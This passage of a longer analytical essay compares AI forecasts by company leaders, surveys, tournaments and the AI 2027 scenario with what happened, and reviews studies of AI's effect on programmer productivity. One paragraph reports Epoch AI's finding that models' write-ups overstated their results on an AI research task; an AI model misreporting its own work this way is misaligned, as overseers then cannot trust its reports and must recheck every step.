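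In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an outside test of a harder task. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had found and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

This doesn't refute OpenAI, because the models had to come up with the central idea themselves, which few people expect of an intern. That is closer to the goal for March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Sol was also no longer OpenAI's best model in September. Two newer models did better on Epoch's task without fully solving it, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

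Epoch also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, which bears more directly on the intern claim. Unreliable reports are a worse problem in an intern than low achievement, because the supervisor has to check every step and loses much of the time the intern was supposed to save. The overstatement also matters for the company's measurements if any of its counts of successful tasks relied on the agents' reports.

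### Companies that promised too little, and a date still to come

OpenAI has also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, was far more than a very small discovery. The delay ratio for significant discoveries is at most 0.6, whichever month of 2025 the prediction was made in. OpenAI could have gained from a bolder forecast, so self-interest can't explain this error. However, the company didn't say which sciences it meant, and mathematics advanced much faster than most.

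Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was more accurate. He thought it likely that AI "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics and dates the forecast to July 2025, when Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". If the forecast came true in October 2026, it took 15 months instead of 12, a ratio of 1.25.

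Anthropic's largest prediction is nearly due. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubts the date, but notes that no other AI company seems to have given an official one. Powerful AI has to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface that a person doing digital work can use, and work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks. Claude has arguably met the standard in mathematics. The standard for digital work is much further off, since the best agent still failed most of the projects on the freelance test in July 2026.

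Amodei's own forecast allowed more time than his company's. At the think tank that same month, he expected much the same thing in two, three or "maybe four years", with 70 or 80 percent confidence. If powerful AI arrives in March 2028, Anthropic's official forecast will have a delay ratio of about 1.5, but Amodei's own will have been right. Whether he is scored as late therefore depends on which forecast the scorer uses.

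### Todd's six to 18 months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looked back over 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that almost everyone had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic. He wrote that readers would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

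The leaders' four predictions can be compared with this range. The table gives each one a score under a generous and a strict reading, using the latest date the speaker allowed.

| Prediction | Generous reading | Ratio | Strict reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code | Anthropic's code | 1.2 to 1.8 | Code at most companies | at least 1.8 |
| Altman, agents at work | Some workers use agents | at most 1 | Companies in general produce noticeably more | at least 1.8 |
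| Musk, smarter than any person | Solves a famous problem that defeated every mathematician | 1.5 | Smarter in general | at least 1.5 |
| OpenAI, research intern | Does assigned tasks with some help | 0.9 | Works alone for days | at least 1.1 |

The generous readings fit Todd's range well. Under the strict readings, all the predictions are still open, so they are consistent with his range but also with a much worse record. Amodei's ratio also depends on using the later end of "three to six months". Using three months instead doubles the ratio, to between 2.3 and 3.5 for Anthropic's own code.

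The upper limit of Todd's range may reflect how far back he looked more than how late leaders tend to be. He looked back over 18 months, so a six-month prediction made at the start of that period could have a known delay ratio of at most 3 by the end. If it had not come true by then, its ratio was still unknown. Longer predictions, such as Anthropic's for powerful AI, had barely begun to come due.

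The choice of predictions matters just as much. Todd wrote down numbers and ranges for his own forecasts in advance, such as 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Company leaders are rarely that specific, so a scorer has to pick statements out of interviews and decide what each one meant. Todd's rule of thumb would be far more convincing if someone tested it on a list of leaders' statements drawn up before the outcomes were known. He also has something at stake, because critics accused his March 2025 article on AI timelines of believing chief executives' hype, and he now argues that the article was too cautious. To his credit, he counts several of his own forecasts as misses.

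Other evidence gives similar numbers. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, "plus or minus a year or two". A three-year forecast that runs a year or two late has a ratio of 1.3 to 1.7. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put progress at 65% of the pace they had forecast in *AI 2027*, an independent group's aggressive scenario, and later at 75%. Those figures give ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3. Both sources are self-assessments, but the typical ratio for short-range AI predictions is probably between 1 and 2, lower than the driverless car companies' median of at least 2.1.

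### Why the public ledgers look so much worse

Several websites keep public ledgers of AI predictions, and company leaders do badly on them. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts, marking one as a hit and four as misses. The misses included all three settled forecasts from company leaders, which were Amodei's 90% forecast, Altman's on agents and Musk's on smarter-than-human AI. The hit was a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wasn't selling a model, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

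Some lists of AI predictions can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't count successful predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for a prediction that comes true. Keenable's list covers only missed deadlines, though Keenable warns that a claim like Altman's, which uses "might", is harder to falsify than a prediction that robotaxis will launch by a given date.

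AI Forecast Ledger can include correct predictions, but it logs "the loudest public predictions", and predictions usually get attention because they are extreme. jessicata describes the same effect in her yearly review. Most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded were overestimates, but she notes that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. Lists like these are unlikely to include a leader's correct prediction that next year's model will be somewhat better.

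Grading rules increase the number of forecasts counted as misses. The remaining miss on AI Forecast Ledger is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase is strong evidence against his advice, but it is a poor measure of his forecast, which was about how well a program would read scans. Hospitals can need more radiologists for many reasons, even while software improves.

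Even with a fair sample and sensible rules, a ledger could report mostly misses while Todd's range was right, because a ledger checks whether an event happened by its deadline, while Todd asks how much longer it took. Keenable states that a later arrival doesn't make the original deadline correct, and Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks a prediction wrong once its date passes, however much progress there has been. Suppose leaders predict ten events for six months ahead, and the events arrive after 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 12, 14, 16, 17 and 18 months. A ledger that checks after six months records one hit and nine misses, but all ten are inside Todd's range, and the median delay ratio is 2.

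A customer who needed a feature by September would have been right to rely on the ledger, but it would have badly misled a student choosing a career, because all ten events happened within a year and a half. The difference grows with the length of the forecast. Applying the same range to OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher gives a date between that month and early 2033.

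## Outside forecasters' predictions of AI progress against what happened

Todd thinks almost everyone except company leaders expected too little from AI. Much of the evidence about these other forecasters comes from surveys whose organisers fixed the wording and the deadline in advance, so in that respect it is better than the evidence about company leaders.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. The participants were specialists in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions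 that had known answers by 2025.

Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
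| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four of these events happened. One low-probability event happening wouldn't show that a forecast was wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 at the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 at the superforecasters'. But a single unexpected advance in language models would raise all the scores together, so the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

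The participants, by contrast, overestimated progress in energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

On all six questions the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about energy, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it happens to do well. Developers of hydrogen plants missed nearly all their opening dates for 2023, but these forecasters were also too optimistic about hydrogen,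 and they weren't announcing plants. Part of the developers' overshoot may therefore have been ordinary optimism.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate. Weak evidence suggests it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. It is therefore unclear whether a trend line would also have matched people on the AI questions, where the scores moved a lot.

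### Forecasts made for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about what would happen in 2025, run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. According to Epoch AI, most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group therefore seemed more likely than other outsiders to overestimate AI.

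The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent forecast, so a number above 1 means that more change happened than the median respondent forecast.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual change divided by forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
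| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

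The forecasts of test scores were good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The starting points are uncertain because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%. If 71.7% is the starting point, only 56% of the predicted SWE-bench gain happened.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated. The question asked about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have confused this with the year's total, which is lower for a growing company. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the year's total. An outdated starting figure explains more of the error. The organisers used an OpenAI number from August, but the correct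 starting total, for the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. About 40% of the error came from the organisers' old number. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, made much the same errors. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about nearly every test except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low. She notes that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom, which is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Revenue isn't the same as usefulness, though, because customers can pay for a product in the hope that it will help them, or because a competitor has bought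 it.

Some respondents also considered what companies would choose to reveal. Several expected labs to publish low scores on Cybench because advertising hacking skill would invite scrutiny, but the labs published high scores. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks this forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much a model could help a novice, but some had expected OpenAI to keep the rating down. In both cases, the respondents who expected companies to play down dangerous abilities underestimated either the companies' candour or the value of advertising those abilities.

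### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Because it includes industry experts, not all its members are outsiders.

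In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The experts had expected this to take five years, and it took weeks. However, a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. Each was worth almost seven points, so GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, about three more than the experts expected for 2026. Several models had also solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones.

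Forecasts of METR's time horizon have a firmer basis. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

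Todd, a panellist, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists were more cautious. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Part of the later rise may come from repairs to the test. Its makers corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and models would have lost points for correct answers where the official answer was wrong. But the score had passed Todd's 2026 forecast months before the repairs.

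Superforecasters again underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Most panellists also underestimated how much AI would be used at work by the end of 2025.

These results probably make the panel look worse than it is, because only forecasts that were too low can be proven wrong before their deadline. Some of the panel's remaining forecasts for 2026 may turn out to be too high, and it has made many forecasts for 2030 and 2040 that nobody can score yet.

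### Researchers and the unsolved problem

In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would reach various milestones. According to Todd, their median date for solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, though OpenAI's solution still awaited formal validation in October. The computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The predicted wait was about 29 years and the actual wait was less than two, so the delay ratio is about 0.06 counting to September or 0.07 counting to November.

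The researchers had no part in selling AI, but many of them presumably worked with language models every day. Their answers had even moved in the wrong direction. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the wait in the 2023 edition of the survey was 27 years, which pointed to 2050. Other forecasts were better but still not good. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do it by the end of 2027.

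A median of 2054 allows some chance of an early solution, so the researchers didn't rule out 2026. They may also have given the date little thought. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that reframing a question can move the answers in these surveys by ten to 15 years. In the 2023 edition, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect full automation of labour until 2116. Some delay is reasonable, since employers would need time to replace people, but 69 years is hard to defend. A forecaster should treat the 2054 figure as evidence that researchers found the prospect remote, and give little weight to the exact year.

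Researchers haven't always been too pessimistic. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that their record as a whole looked "just right". Forecasters on the site Metaculus had mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

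The direction of the error can also depend on who chooses the question. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review written by an investor, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and later grades its own predictions. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, and the report says the wrong ones mostly failed on timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later. People who pick events they expect to see will mostly err by being early. Someone who has to give a number for next year's test score can guess too low as easily as too high, so these surveys can show that forecasters underestimated progress, which a list of bold predictions usually can't.

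### AI 2027, behind schedule and then ahead

*AI 2027* is the main example of outsiders expecting too much. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025 as a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story gives dated figures for test scores, revenue, computing power and other quantities, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, could compare its pace of progress with what happened.

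They express the result as a pace, and the delay ratio is one divided by that pace. If a company's revenue takes ten months to reach a level it reached in 6.5 months in the story, progress is at 65% of the predicted pace and the delay ratio is 10/6.5, or about 1.5.

Their overall estimate rose from 65% in February 2026 to 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, for ratios between 1.4 and 1.1.

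The estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want these to dominate, so they averaged within each category first and got 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The same data therefore support any ratio from 1.2 to 1.7. The August revision also dropped some old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. One of those was badly wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by then, but the best model scored 74.5%. Some of the apparent acceleration between February and August may come from no longer counting that miss.

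The individual quantities differed more than the average suggests. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story, though by the spring valuations were about on trend, according to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. Even the forecasters who expected the fastest progress in capability underestimated revenue from the start. In their story, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

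The biggest miss in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was on how much AI is on the public's mind, where the survey chosen to measure this showed no progress. Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up work on AI software, was also well behind the prediction. The forecasters had guessed too high a level for early 2025 and lowered it after a later study by METR. They thought uplift had only reached their original estimate for early 2025 by the end of that year. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that the grade for uplift is "arguably" too harsh, because uplift had clearly grown during 2025. The objection is fair for anyone interested in the rate of growth, but anyone who planned around the predicted level would still have expected too much uplift.

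In August, the speed-up in AI progress caused by AI itself was still well behind *AI 2027*. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027* (19 months instead of 24, a ratio of 0.8). In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. On these figures, a forecaster who had assumed that the August lag would continue would have been wrong within months. But METR's estimate is rough, and a value near the bottom of its range would put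 the speed-up behind *AI 2027* again.

*AI 2027* wasn't its authors' median forecast, either. It described the path they thought most likely, which can be faster than the median because delays can be very long while progress can only be so fast. Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, against December 2028 in the group's model. The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that they made the April change because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. They moved the dates earlier again in November.

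### Why so many forecasts were too low

One explanation is that forecasters discounted company claims too far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* fits this explanation, reporting that its panel's forecasts mostly "fall far short" of lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence. But forecasters can disagree with Altman or Amodei without having started from their claims and discounted them. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030, and so were closer to the companies' view, were no more accurate than the rest, and the tiny difference favoured the sceptics.

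Correctly discounting a company's current score can make a forecast of next year's score worse if the forecaster doesn't also allow for how fast scores are rising. FrontierMath is a small example. The 24% that the organisers listed for o3 was OpenAI's figure, and Epoch AI's later result of about 10% justified some distrust. But the result for 2025 was 40.7%. To predict that, a forecaster who correctly started from 10% would have had to expect the score to quadruple within the year, while one who believed OpenAI would have had to expect a much smaller rise.

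Todd also blames his low forecasts on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. The panel's time-horizon forecasts look similar. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. Around the same time, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the faster trend since 2024 to estimate that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would give 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

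This explanation works less well for revenue. AI Digest's respondents mostly said they were extrapolating from twofold to threefold annual growth, and Cotra had heard from other sources that revenue was growing three- to fourfold. They followed a recent trend, or came close to it, but growth then rose to 4.8-fold. No trend line drawn in 2024 would have predicted that increase. Extrapolation would also have misled a careful outsider about Waymo, in that case by predicting too many rides.

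The other mistake concerns tests with a maximum score. Todd had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the same step as one from 2% to 4%, when the second is a doubling and corresponds to a rise from 10% to 20%. That can't continue indefinitely, because a score can't exceed 100%, so forecasters often use the log-odds instead. If $p$ is the score, its log-odds are

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and steady progress adds the same amount to $L$ each year. FrontierMath went from 2% to 40.7% in 2025, which took $L$ from −3.89 to −0.38, a gain of 3.51. The same gain in 2026 brings $L$ to 3.14, or a score of 96%. Adding the same number of percentage points instead gives only 79%. The actual score was 94% by September, which is very close to the log-odds forecast with a few months to spare, though it was measured on the corrected test.

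On a percentage scale, steady improvement looks slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. People who think in percentage points would therefore tend to underestimate progress when scores are low and overestimate it when they are high. The AI Digest results roughly follow this pattern. Respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% or 72%. But four tests are very few, and some respondents overestimated SWE-bench for a different reason. They had the S-shaped curve in mind and expected the steep part to last longer. The explanation also doesn't apply to revenue or time horizons, which have no maximum.

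General timidity among forecasters seems a less likely explanation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events mostly happened about as often as the crowd predicted, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The tournament's forecasters were also far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which general timidity would not easily explain.

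The surveys can't separate these explanations, because nobody varied one cause while holding the others fixed. Few respondents gave reasons, and those reasons were often vague, such as "extrapolate previous trends". The groups also differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. AI Digest's respondents predicted test scores more accurately than the tournament's superforecasters, but they were also newer to the field, more excited about AI, and forecasting one year ahead instead of three.

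The low forecasts for FrontierMath, programming tests, time horizons and revenue may all result from one acceleration that began in 2024, in which case they count as a single surprise rather than several independent mistakes. But Planned Obsolescence found that language models had already surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Two surprises in the same direction make a lasting bias more plausible, though they are far from proof, particularly given the good record of the 2016 survey.

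The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Forecasters who misread a bounded scale only need to switch to log-odds. Those who expected the old trend to return have to decide how far to trust the new one, and could now err in the opposite direction. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to judge this midway. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance each of managing by December and five harder ones with a 20% chance each, so she expected about five successes. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she checked them on 13 August, with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

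That would be a delay ratio of about 0.7 to 0.8, but her count of completed tasks gives weaker support. AI had clearly completed two tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel, and had arguably produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps without writing the paper to explain it. That is two to four successes, compared with about three at an even pace. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but she had not yet seen an AI that could organise a wedding and was unsure whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

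## Claims about productivity and use at work

Test scores don't show how much AI helps people at work, so claims about productivity and adoption need separate evidence. Programmers are the best group to start with, because researchers have been timing them with and without AI since 2022.

### Two experiments with opposite results

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on it, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone could search the internet and see the twelve automatic tests that the program had to pass. Pay ranged from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160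 for finishing in under half an hour. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%.

"The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity" reports that programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a coding task in an average of 71 minutes, compared with 161 for those without it, a 55.8% reduction in time. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, so this is a vendor claim, but a much better one than most. They assigned people at random and published a wide confidence interval for the reduction, from 21% to 89%. The usual summary, "55.8% faster", understates the result, because finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working about 2.3 times as fast.

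The number covers little, because it comes from one short exercise and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the code. They warned that the benefit might vary between tasks, but suggested that the same gain across all American computer and mathematical jobs, whose pay was about 2% of GDP, would noticeably affect economic growth. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cites the experiment under the heading "Generative AI redefines developer productivity".

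Later studies mostly found smaller gains than GitHub did. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, mentions a laboratory study by the consultancy McKinsey that found savings similar to GitHub's, but reports that every study of a broader population found smaller ones. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, at three organisations, found about half of GitHub's figure. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, found that programmers with AI were about 21% faster.

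METR, the research organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, then got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers listed real tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, including the time spent on any changes reviewers asked for.

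The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Both results can be right. The freelancers started with only skeleton code and could stop once their program passed twelve tests. Similar programs had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. METR's programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They knew where a change belonged and what reviewers would accept, and the AI often lacked that information. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and lost more time on the tasks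 they knew best. Model quality can't explain the difference, because METR's programmers had much better models.

METR (2025) thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more reliable lesson than that AI slows programmers down. The Copilot experiment supports this, although its participants underestimated the benefit. They guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Since self-reports can err in either direction, forecasters can't correct them just by subtracting a fixed amount.

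### Why the 2025 slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It cut the new recruits' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but both estimates show a speedup, whereas the first trial found a slowdown.

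METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. The keenest AI users tended not to take part, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

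Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide a large gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 54 hours out of 200, or 27%. If the programmer withholds those three tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a historical result, and it is a mistake to cite it as the current effect of AI. METR has no equally reliable experimental number to replace it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that isn't very important.

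There are good reasons to doubt the survey's numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know how badly people estimate these gains, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though the trial studied different people doing different work.

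The most favourable recent evidence is the November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but outsiders now have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

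### More code, but not much more software

Coding speed, however accurately measured, doesn't show how much more software a company will finish. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of coding, project tracking and meetings to follow about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review.

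The number of tasks and projects the firms completed barely rose, and the small increase could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found a bottleneck in code review, where colleagues check each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

Counting lines of code is a poor way to measure progress. In METR's 2025 trial, when programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take, even though they took longer to finish. A prediction such as Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of the code, could therefore come true with little effect on how much software anyone ships.

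Mert Demirer, an economist who worked on the Copilot experiment, has since reached a similar conclusion with two colleagues. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, they found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

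Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain can shrink this much. If writing code takes a share $s$ of the work and AI makes that part $k$ times as fast, total output is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

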